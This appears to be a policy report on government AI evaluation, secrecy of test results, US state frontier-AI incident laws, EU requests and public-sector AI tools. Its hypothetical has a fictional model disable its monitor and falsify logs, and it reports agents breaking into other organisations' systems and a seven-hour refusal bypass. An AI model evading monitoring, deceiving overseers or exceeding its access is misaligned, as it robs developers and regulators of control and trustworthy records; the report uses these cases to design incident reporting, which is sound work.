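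The article relied on unnamed sources. The White House did not deny it, and a spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. Some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. If they were right, the halt was partly about who controls testing and not only about security.

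Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's published work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, and asked only that the centre be allowed to publish "to the extent possible".

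Democrats followed in August, when five senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They complained of a "black-box" process that could push customers towards Chinese models. Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary why the centre could not publish its assessments and why it kept losing its leaders. Khanna (2026) also complained that the centre no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under Trump's AI Action Plan. He wanted answers by 1 September. In November the White House still gave the Associated Press no specific answers about the centre.

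The centre has kept publishing some work, though. NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models since June: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes advice that the centre published in October, written with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, on handling incidents in which AI agents escape control. The last assessments on NIST's list devoted to American models date from before June 2025, when the centre still had its original name. American models have since appeared in its reports for comparison with Chinese ones.

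The public therefore seems to have lost less information from the June order than the headlines suggested, partly because it had less to begin with. Officials either relaxed the order for Chinese models or never meant it to cover them. As a result, a hospital choosing software can read about the weaknesses of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, but the American government tells it much less about the Californian model it is more likely to buy.

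The government's new voluntary testing framework is also secret. It was still unpublished in early October, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that later that autumn Cairncross's office refused to hand over key documents about it. The administration had already reached an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for them.

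### What to keep secret

There are good reasons not to publish everything. The Heron team's prompt would help a criminal as much as it helps Tarn's engineers. If the team published its practice networks, the next model might be trained on them and break in from memory. A developer may also show less to a unit that reveals every weakness. Budd himself worried about foreign governments stealing American technology.

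Secrecy also hides mistakes. The centre gave GLM-5.2 two different scores on the same hacking test within a week, and outsiders can ask why only because it published both. Even a published score may not be enough. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. To judge a score, outsiders need to see the steps the agent took, or at least know who reviewed them.

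Other governments also lose out when test results aren't published. After AISI published its April evaluation of Mythos, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said that "many other countries" wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Testers in France and Canada didn't have the model, so without AISI's evaluation their governments would have had to rely largely on Anthropic's account.

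Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute in New York, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He argued that officials should explain such decisions in public because so much depends on them.

There is a strong case for keeping attack methods, unrepaired flaws and the contents of tests secret, but a weak one for withholding the fact that a test took place, the version tested, the overall result and the name of the official who received it. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws shows that useful information can be published without the sensitive details. It came out about two months after the tests and explained what an attacker could have done, but left out the instructions for doing it. The five senators suggested something similar when they asked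 for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary.

For Heron, the team could publish the counts, the number of attempts, the margin of error and the seven hours the bypass took. It would keep the prompt and the networks private and let a second team with security clearances repeat a sample of the runs. The team should publish by default on a fixed date, say 30 days after release. An official who wants a delay would have to give a signed reason and set a new date. Without a set date, a pause "while an order is implemented" can continue indefinitely.

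### Signs that nobody is using the results

Dates are the easiest thing to check. If the Heron report arrives in April, the minister can't use it to prepare for a release in March. The American centre dated its GLM-5.2 assessment 8 July, three weeks after the model became publicly available to download, and published it on 17 July. The assessment still helped companies decide whether to use GLM-5.2, but it was too late for anyone preparing for the model's release.

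A missing decision-maker is harder to spot, because plenty of people may still have read the report. The American centre's tests seem to have had little effect on the June export controls, and Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. A unit can guard against this by naming one official in the test plan, next to the decision the result should inform. If it can't name anyone, it should ask whether the test is worth running.

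The same official should reply in writing, even if only to say "received, no action, because hospitals already have the patch". Units should also reply to their readers. In July 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet AISI, and nobody confirmed the request until September. MPs who can't get a meeting will have trouble using AISI's findings when they question ministers or amend a bill.

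An old attack that works on a new model is the sign that a developer hasn't used a test result. If the Heron prompt gets past the refusals of Tarn's next release, the tester should find out whether the report never reached the right engineer or Tarn decided that the repair wasn't worth the effort.

A threshold agreed before the test gives the clearest evidence of whether a minister is using the result. Heron's 22 networks exceeded the agreed threshold of 20. If no warning has gone out to hospitals by the end of March, and nobody has written down why, the minister isn't using the result.

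## Building and testing the tools that carry out policy

The agreement to warn hospitals if Heron broke into 20 networks bound only the few officials who made it. A law has to apply to companies that never agreed to it, and the officials who carry it out may join years after it passes. Legislators usually write one sentence, such as "report critical safety incidents within 72 hours", and leave others to work out how to handle a report that arrives on a Sunday night.

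New York is now working out how to carry out its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law, published by the New York State Senate as *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties. California passed a similar law in 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying it out will matter around the world.

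### What one sentence requires

Suppose the RAISE Act applies to Tarn. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a Tarn engineer finds that while working on the company's own code, Heron switched off the program that monitors it and wrote false log entries to hide this.

Tarn first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". The Act lists four kinds, and three require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. Heron hurt nobody, which leaves the fourth kind, where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Heron clearly deceived its developer in this way. Whether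 the risk rose materially depends on what Heron could have done unwatched, so a lawyer and an AI safety researcher should write guidance together, with examples of incidents that qualify and incidents that don't.

The 72 hours start when Tarn determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. If the false log entries are clear enough to support that belief, the report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday, even if Tarn's lawyers are still debating on Wednesday whether an incident happened. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which will run the system, already receives cybersecurity reports on a 72-hour clock. That clock starts only once a company has determined that an incident occurred, according to Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*. Because the RAISE Act's clock can also start at reasonable belief, it is harder for a company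 to gain time by delaying its determination. The guidance still has to explain whose knowledge counts, because Tarn could argue that one engineer's suspicion on a Friday evening isn't the company's belief.

The Act requires the form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official would also want to know which version of Heron was involved and whether it is still running. A long form slows people down, so it makes sense to keep the first report short and ask for the rest later. The Act says only that a developer "may" amend its report, but it also lets the state add reporting requirements, such as information after an incident, so officials could require a second report within, say, ten days. Whoever designs the form should test it with an engineer who has been through an incident and knows what a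 company can find out in three days.

Tarn's report would interest criminals because it describes how Heron evaded its monitoring. The channel therefore has to check that the sender works for Tarn, encrypt the report and limit who can open it. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they need a separate channel because nobody can check their identity in the same way. Building all this takes a software engineer and a security specialist, who both have to stay on part-time to maintain it. They should also set up a phone number for when the portal is down.

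Someone then has to sort the reports. Officials must review every report from a developer but can choose which ones from the public to review. If developers send 12 a year and the public sends 600, one analyst reading ten a day needs about three months to read them all once. Most of the public's reports will probably be about chatbots that gave bad answers. The analyst should look for people in immediate danger, models that are still running, and faults that other companies' models may share. Tarn's report should be reviewed first if Heron still has access to the company's code.

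A duty officer makes sure that someone sees it before Tuesday. A desk staffed day and night needs at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. Having six people take turns on call from home is cheaper, but whoever is on call must be able to ring Tarn and wake a tester. They also need an arrangement with the police. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This doesn't replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), so the police could hear about an incident two days before the state's AI specialists do.

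The database should have one record for each incident, with all the reports about it attached, so that an amended report doesn't look like a second incident. It should also record who decided what, and when. From 2028 the state must publish anonymised totals every year. With so few large developers, readers may guess which company had an incident, so the data manager has to decide how much detail is safe to publish.

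Finally, an investigator who can read agents' logs asks Tarn what Heron did while unmonitored, and a lawyer decides what to do if Tarn doesn't answer. The Act doesn't give the office the power to test Heron directly. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A small version of this system might need seven people: a lawyer, a safety researcher, a software engineer, a security specialist, an analyst, a data manager and an investigator. Six of them could share the on-call duty. At $300,000 each, the round figure used earlier, the seven would cost $2.1 million a year. New York can charge the office's costs to the large developers, so unlike the American testing centre, the office doesn't depend on a yearly vote for its money.

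### Four systems and who runs them

| | New York | California | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | RAISE Act | SB 53 | SB 315 | AI Act |
| Main tool | Registration and 72-hour incident reports | 15-day incident reports | Yearly independent audits | Requests for information |
| Start | Registration opened November 2026; reports from January 2027 | January 2026 | Law from January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2026 |
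| Office in charge | DIGIT, part of DFS | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | AI Office |
| Technical staff | DFS specialists, new recruits and a university centre | The state's cybersecurity centre | Auditors hired by the developer | The AI Office's technical staff |

New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. A large developer must give its business names, its addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something important changes. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a developer "large". The Act also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. That is a much stronger threat, but a state spokesperson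 wouldn't explain how enforcement would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. For daily work, the three contacts may be the most useful part of the register, and DIGIT (the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust) can test them by calling outside office hours.

DIGIT is very new. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). When his appointment was announced in September, DFS specialists in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the system, and more full-time staff were due to join (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). A new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate models independently and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks in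 which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The centre began with a $30 million gift and $25 million from the state, according to the state university system (SUNY 2026).

A separate unit in the attorney general's office will lead enforcement. Its head, Cristy Phillips, comes from that office's Economic Justice Division, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Lawyers are well suited to running a register and pursuing fines, but New York will also need people who can read Tarn's logs, and they may be hard to find. In a November survey by an association of state chief information officers, cited by StateScoop, 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge, though the survey was about managing AI across state government, not specifically about frontier developers.

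California asks for the same four items as New York but gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Tarn would have until the Saturday two weeks later to report what Heron did. The extra time should allow a fuller report, but the report may come too late to help another company with the same fault. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the reporting portal, which also accepts developers' regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Emergency services are used to handling urgent reports and cybersecurity centres are used to confidential ones, but either may lack staff who understand why a model would falsify a log.

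The two states also differ on who can change the schedule for those summaries, which are normally due every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and needs only to inform the state. In New York, officials must agree to the change, and DFS expects each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

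In Illinois, developers must also report incidents within 72 hours to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, according to Cooley (2026), a law firm. The Illinois law differs from others in requiring a yearly audit of large developers. Under the independence rules listed in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, payment can't depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The auditor must also know frontier model safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This lets a state with few AI specialists use outside experts at the developer's expense. But the developer picks the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year.

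An audit is also narrower than a test. Suppose Tarn promises in its safety framework to spend 60 hours trying to get past Heron's refusals before each release. An auditor can find Tarn in compliance because it spent the 60 hours, even though the government's tester got past the refusals in seven hours.

The Illinois law has two gaps that need filling before the first audits. It requires auditors to assess a developer's "internal controls" in detail but doesn't define the term, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, so two auditors could examine quite different things. It also lets the developer redact the audit report before sending it to the state. The law limits the reasons for redaction, but officials who can't see the full text will have trouble telling whether a reason is genuine. The state should ask for a way to inspect the unredacted copy, which the developer has to keep anyway.

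### The AI Office's first requests

The EU has gone further than the American states in one respect, because its AI Office has already used its tool on dozens of companies. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU and saw the process at first hand, and because the 24th was a Monday and the 29th a Saturday. Both dates could be right if the Office sent the requests in batches.

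The companies that hadn't summarised their training data also had to explain how they comply with copyright law. In a second set of requests, the Commission asked about safety and security, independent evaluations, and how developers monitor their models after release. It hasn't named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request about some AI systems. But a developer of a general-purpose model that ignores one risks the same fine as a developer that refuses to give the Office access to its model.

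Processing the replies to a request takes much longer than sending it. At three working days each, 30 replies would occupy one reviewer for 18 weeks, and the replies about safety need a reviewer with different skills. The Office has since filled its long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser, who will support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler. These channels should help it notice false answers, because a developer's customers and staff often know things that a regulator doesn't, but they also add to the documents the Office has to read.

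### Trying a tool on past cases

The easiest way to test a reporting rule is to apply it to past incidents. California's law didn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The remaining criterion is deception against the developer, but the agents' main target was another company.

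New York's definition of a critical safety incident is identical to California's. Unless officials or legislators add to it, New York could open its reporting system in January and receive no report if the most serious AI incident of 2026 happened again. The other cases from that summer might not qualify either. When Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, the harm was also far too small. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure comes closest to qualifying, because the developer was the target, but a company lawyer could still dispute whether there was deception or an increase in catastrophic risk.

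A proper trial needs harmless cases too, or a rule that catches everything will look perfect. Two officials might separately decide which of the same 30 past events a developer must report, including service failures and chatbots that gave wrong answers. If they disagree on eight, the wording is too vague, and they can try new wording on the same events. "Any unauthorised access by a model to somebody else's computer" would catch the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the thousands of edits that AI agents made to a German wiki, if anyone was free to edit it. The final version should also be tested on events the drafters haven't seen, since it is easy to write a rule that fits 30 known cases and fails on the next one.

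### Running it in parallel, and trying to cheat it

In a *parallel run*, the new tool operates alongside the old method for a while, but officials rely only on the old method. Suppose DIGIT wants software to sort incoming reports. For three months, the software sorts the reports while the analyst still reads all of them, and nobody acts on the software's ranking. Officials then look at every report on which the analyst and the software disagreed. This doubles the work for three months, but it prevents harm if the software wrongly puts a report at the bottom.

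From January, the three American states will accidentally have something like a parallel run of their incident reporting systems. A developer that operates in all three may have to report one incident three times, to different offices and on two different deadlines. If California learns of an incident that was never reported to New York, either one state's definition is faulty or a developer broke the rules. The offices will discover this only if they compare records. New York's and California's laws both allow officials to pass reports to some other government bodies, so the offices should agree early on what they can share.

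DIGIT can also rehearse its handling of incident reports. National Law Review advises developers to simulate an incident to see whether staff recognise it and reach the right people. The state should test its own response by sending a fictitious report late on a Saturday and timing how long a person takes to reply.

Companies will look for ways around a rule, so somebody in government should look for them first. DIGIT could pay a lawyer and a former AI company engineer to spend a week looking for legal ways to keep Tarn's incident off the register. They might describe the work on Tarn's code as an evaluation designed to provoke deception, which the definition excludes. Or they might file a report on time but include too little for anyone to act on.

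They would also find a gap in the definition of a large developer. A start-up with $5 billion from investors but no product has no revenue, so it isn't "large" and doesn't have to register, publish a safety framework or send quarterly summaries. It must still report incidents, but the Act's penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. A bill that two New York legislators introduced in October would close part of this gap by covering frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

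Every tool also needs a set date for review. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The law doesn't require the department to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed in the summer. New York's yearly reports can recommend any change to the Act, but the first isn't due until 2028.

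### Ten dangerous models out of 200

Some tools have to sort models and not just reports. Suppose developers release 200 models a year that might need close examination, and 10 of them are dangerous. The government can't examine all 200 as thoroughly as Heron, so it runs a quick test first, called a *screen*. The screen catches 90% of the dangerous models and clears 95% of the others. (All these figures are invented.)

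The screen flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 190 safe models, or an average of 9.5 a year. About half of its roughly 19 flags are therefore wrong, even though it classifies at least 90% of each group correctly. Safe models are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces about as many flags as a high success rate among the dangerous ones. If only 2 of the 200 models were dangerous, the same error rates would make about 85% of the flags wrong.

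Officials can change these numbers by moving the threshold, the score at which the screen flags a model. With a lower threshold, the screen catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. Suppose it catches 98% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones at a low threshold, but catches 60% and clears 99% at a high one.

| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Dangerous models missed |
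|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.8 | 38 | 47.8 | 79% | 0.2 |
| Middle | 9 | 9.5 | 18.5 | 51% | 1 |
| High | 6 | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24% | 4 |

The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged model. If a team of four examines each one for 30 days, it can examine about 12 a year. The high threshold would then occupy one team for eight months a year, the middle one would need a team and a half, and the low one would need four teams. At $300,000 a year per person, each examination costs about $100,000, excluding computing. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches three more dangerous models for about $1.1 million, or about $350,000 each. Moving from the middle to the low one costs another $2.9 million and catches only 0.8 more, or nearly $3.7 million per extra model caught. A minister might well pay that if a missed model could shut down hospitals. But if flagged models were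 banned from release, the low threshold would keep 38 safe models off the market every year, and hardly anyone would defend it.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the three state laws is a screen of this kind. It takes little work to apply, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, but the amount of computing used is only a rough guide to a model's danger. That is acceptable as long as exceeding the threshold leads mainly to paperwork, but the threshold would be a poor basis for deciding which models the public may use.

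Officials also have to find out how well their screen works, and they can't learn this from ordinary operation because the dangerous model it misses looks just like the 180 or so that it rightly clears. If they examined 20 cleared models at random, they would have only an 11% chance of finding the missed one. Testing the screen on past models whose dangers are already known is much more informative, but still imprecise. If the screen catches 9 out of 10 known dangerous models, the 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from about 60% to 98%, so the table's middle row could understate the number of missed models by three a year. Outsiders can't run even this test on the classified American benchmark.

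### Does building early lock in bad rules?

A serious objection to building any of these tools now is that nobody yet knows which incidents matter most or which measurements predict danger. Once a state has a portal, a form and trained staff, and companies have hired people to fill in the form, both have a reason to keep things as they are. Other governments then copy the rule because it exists. The state laws give this objection some support. New York adopted California's definition of an incident before anyone had tried it on a case like the Hugging Face attack, and Illinois uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

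But a trial exposes flaws in a rule that can go unnoticed for years on paper. California's definition had been in force for about six months when the attack showed what it left out. So far, these rules also look easier to change than the objection assumes. In August OpenAI itself called for California to amend the law and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November the state published its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The New York bill would make companies report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours and have state-licensed examiners check their claims. Its sponsors introduced it two months before the original Act was due to take effect, and New York had already repealed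 and rewritten the main part of that Act in March.

But a trial only helps if somebody can act on the results, and that depends on where the rule is written. DIGIT can change its form or on-call rota in a week, and it can add reporting requirements by regulation. It has to persuade the legislature to change the definition in the Act. It is therefore safest to start with the parts that any version of the law would need, such as the secure channel, duty officer and list of contacts, and to keep definitions and thresholds in regulations where the law allows it.

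State officials also have to plan for the possibility that the federal government will stop them. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Spangler, and a draft bill in Congress would override some of them. The RAISE Act partly allows for this, because New York can accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule if it gets a copy at the same time. New York would then still need the portal, the duty officer and the database, even if Congress wrote the definition.

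## Building and buying AI systems for public services

A government that regulates AI companies is usually one of their customers too. British probation officers use AI to summarise meetings, and English councils use it to turn old planning maps into data. Somebody in government has to decide whether each tool is worth having, whether to build or buy it, and how to tell when it goes wrong.

### A pile of letters

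Suppose a benefits agency receives 4,000 letters a week and takes up to nine days to open them. About 80 of them come from people about to lose their homes. The minister wants the agency to "use AI". The technologist's first job is to find out what causes the delay, because if the post room is short of staff, the agency should hire more. In this case, urgent letters wait because they look like all the others, and a language model could plausibly sort them.

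The technologist takes two weeks to build a prototype on Heron, Tarn's fictional model. It works on the ten letters in the demonstration, which proves very little. For a proper test, the agency collects 1,000 old letters, including handwritten and rambling ones, and two caseworkers mark the urgent ones without seeing Heron's answers. Heron finds 88% of the urgent letters. The UK's Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team of engineers who build AI tools for government, took a similar approach with Extract, its tool for planning documents. According to MHCLG Digital's *Extract using AI to unlock historic planning data* (2025), the team paired old documents with correct modern records. The set included awkward cases but was small enough for the team to improve the tool quickly.

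A lawyer can then draft the contract, but may not think to require notice of every new model version, which a customer needs as much as a tester does. The technologist adds this requirement, along with time to rerun the 1,000 letters on each new version, a log of every answer, and a way to take the agency's data elsewhere.

Once it is running, Heron misses about ten urgent letters a week. If it flags 200 letters, those ten are among the other 3,800, and an official who reads 100 of these at random each week will find one about once a month. The agency should therefore also trace complaints about evictions back to the letters that came before them.

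### AI in American agencies

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) covers 2023 to 2025. It is based on agencies' lists of their AI uses, federal job adverts, memoranda from the White House's budget office, replies to a public request for information, and interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies.

Agencies listed 710 AI uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total each year from 2023 to 2025. In 2025, agencies with more than 15,000 employees listed an average of 211 uses, compared with 48 for midsize agencies and five for small ones. The number of agencies reporting any AI use rose from 21 to 41, but the large agencies' share of uses also grew, from 69% in 2024 to 76% in 2025.

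These counts are rough. The Defense Department doesn't have to report, clearer instructions probably raised the totals, and some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally more than once.

Brookings names four main obstacles: too few technical staff, a risk-averse culture, rules on buying and funding, and public distrust. Just under 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Several technologists who had taken a pilot into wider use said they had needed a manager who explicitly gave them room to experiment. Agencies start planning a budget 18 months before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Surveying the public about a new tool can require an approval that takes six to nine months.

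The lists also often lack required information about agencies' riskiest systems. In 2025 agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision. Agencies must describe how they tested these systems, how they monitor them and how people can appeal, but some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use. Outsiders can't tell whether an agency skipped a test or ran it without reporting it.

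Most agencies didn't say who had built their systems. Where they did, contractors had worked on 72% of the systems in full use, but on only about half of those still in development. Agencies may be learning to do more themselves, or they may be able to build a prototype but not finish it. British experience supports the second explanation. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that departments could pilot AI well but were slow to scale it. They struggled to show its value early, buy what they needed and prepare their data. Departments also kept repeating one another's work, so the service now favours fewer, larger projects.

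### Consult, a tool for reading the public's opinions

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials traditionally read a sample to draw up a list of themes, then read every response and record which themes it mentions. i.AI built a tool called Consult to do most of this work.

DSIT's *Consult*, an official transparency record, describes a tool that first works out whether each response agrees or disagrees with the proposal. The tool then generates topics, merges duplicates and rewords the topics neutrally. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model assigns the approved topics to each response. In the published trials, officials then checked these assignments on screen.

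i.AI measures accuracy with an *F1 score*, which penalises both wrong themes and missed ones. Suppose an official finds themes A, B and C in a response and Consult finds only A and B. Everything Consult found is right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three themes, so its recall is 2/3. The F1 score is 2 ÷ (1/precision + 1/recall) = 2 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 0.8, and i.AI averages this over all responses.

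*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live trial of Consult, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI (i.AI) then tried Consult on evidence sent to a review of the water industry, and the UK government reported the results in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The largest trial, described in i.AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), involved 125 reviewers and concerned disability benefits.

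| Consultation | Consult compared with a reviewer (F1) | Two reviewers compared with each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

On these figures, Consult agrees with people at least as well as they agree with each other. But in the Scottish and benefits trials, the reviewers saw Consult's choices before making their own, which made it easy to accept a plausible choice. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports tests with and without this effect for a similar tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool scored 0.75 against people who hadn't seen its answers and 0.93 against people who had. The two tests used different questions, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the effect, but it is large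 enough to suggest that 0.82 is too high.

Consult's scores on responses from an organised campaign on disability benefits raise another doubt. In the first phase, it scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second, it scored 0.86 against a single set, which Incubator for AI finds encouraging. But a score that nearly doubles between phases must depend heavily on the procedure, perhaps on the list of themes or on who did the checking.

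For the water review, the government announced that Consult matched at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because it had two chances to match and each group had only one. According to *Insights*, i.AI's list of its evaluations, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64–69% of responses. This is a fairer figure to compare with the 55%, and it is still higher.

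Makinson and colleagues argue that mistakes on single responses matter little, because policymakers mostly want to know which themes are most common. That is largely true, but in the question they use as an illustration, Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 mentions to theme B's 277, while the reviewers counted 250 for A and 329 for B. In four of the six questions, one theme's position differed by four or five places between Consult's ranking and the reviewers'.

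Consult also rarely flagged responses that fit no theme on the list. Reviewers marked responses as "Other" 793 times, compared with 47 for Consult. The reviewers later thought that Consult's original long list had covered most of these responses, and that they should have changed its themes less. So some of the error came from the reviewers' changes, a step meant to keep people in control. In the benefits trial, where officials chose themes from the long list, reviewers found a suitable theme for all but 4.5% of responses. Consult also did equally well in that trial on answers from people with and without disabilities.

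### Two hours and £240

The government says Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Reviewers in the benefits trial took a median of 19 seconds per answer. At that speed, the experts could check about 4,000 answers in 22 hours, so they must have checked only a sample.

The 50,000 responses were also less varied than they might appear, because 48,345 of the 50,114 came through four campaigns (Independent Water Commission, 2025). The Commission, which ran the review, had its own experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups, which probably contained much of the detailed evidence. AI will also make it easier for campaigns to produce responses. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026)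 quotes Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin, who warns that officials need to stop people from gaming consultations as well as analyse what arrives.

Estimates of the saving differ widely. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an i.AI project page, says Consult is 400 times cheaper than existing methods, which can cost up to £100,000 per consultation. The Department for Transport expects its own tool to save 50–70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation, making it two to three times cheaper. The i.AI figure seems to come from comparing a consultant's largest bill with the cost of running the software, since £100,000 ÷ 400 is £250. The transport estimate covers the whole job, including reviewing themes and writing the report. After one consultation with only 800 responses, officials still had to read them all to write the report. A department planning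 its budget should therefore use the transport estimate.

The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* describes early tests of Extract in which a manual task of one to two hours took under a minute. In May 2026, after research with more than 30 planning authorities, i.AI estimated that Extract cuts the total time for creating digital records by only about half, because a person has to correct what it produces.

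i.AI deserves credit for publishing results that undercut its own demonstrations. It has also been cautious about expanding Consult. DSIT's *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* promised in 2025 that major consultations would soon use it without officials checking every response. By September 2026 i.AI was testing it on a few live consultations, had closed it to new ones, and planned a wider release in 2027.

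Canada's innovation ministry used AI to sort about 64,600 answers on national AI strategy. The ministry reported a success rate of at least 90% but didn't explain how it judged success, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, found that the ministry's summary of 32 expert papers softened their criticism of the government's slowness. Geist also used AI summaries for the comparison, but readers can check those against the papers, which the ministry published. The ministry did not publish the public's answers, so readers can't check how the AI sorted them.

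### A Dutch risk score without reasons

A person who checks Consult can read the response, but Dutch officials who checked claims for childcare benefit had less information. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with high scores, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no explanation of the score. They therefore could not tell whether it reflected a missing document or the applicant's citizenship.

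The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay large sums, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause. Harsh rules also made parents repay everything after small mistakes, and officials pursued fraud in other ways too. The Dutch data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

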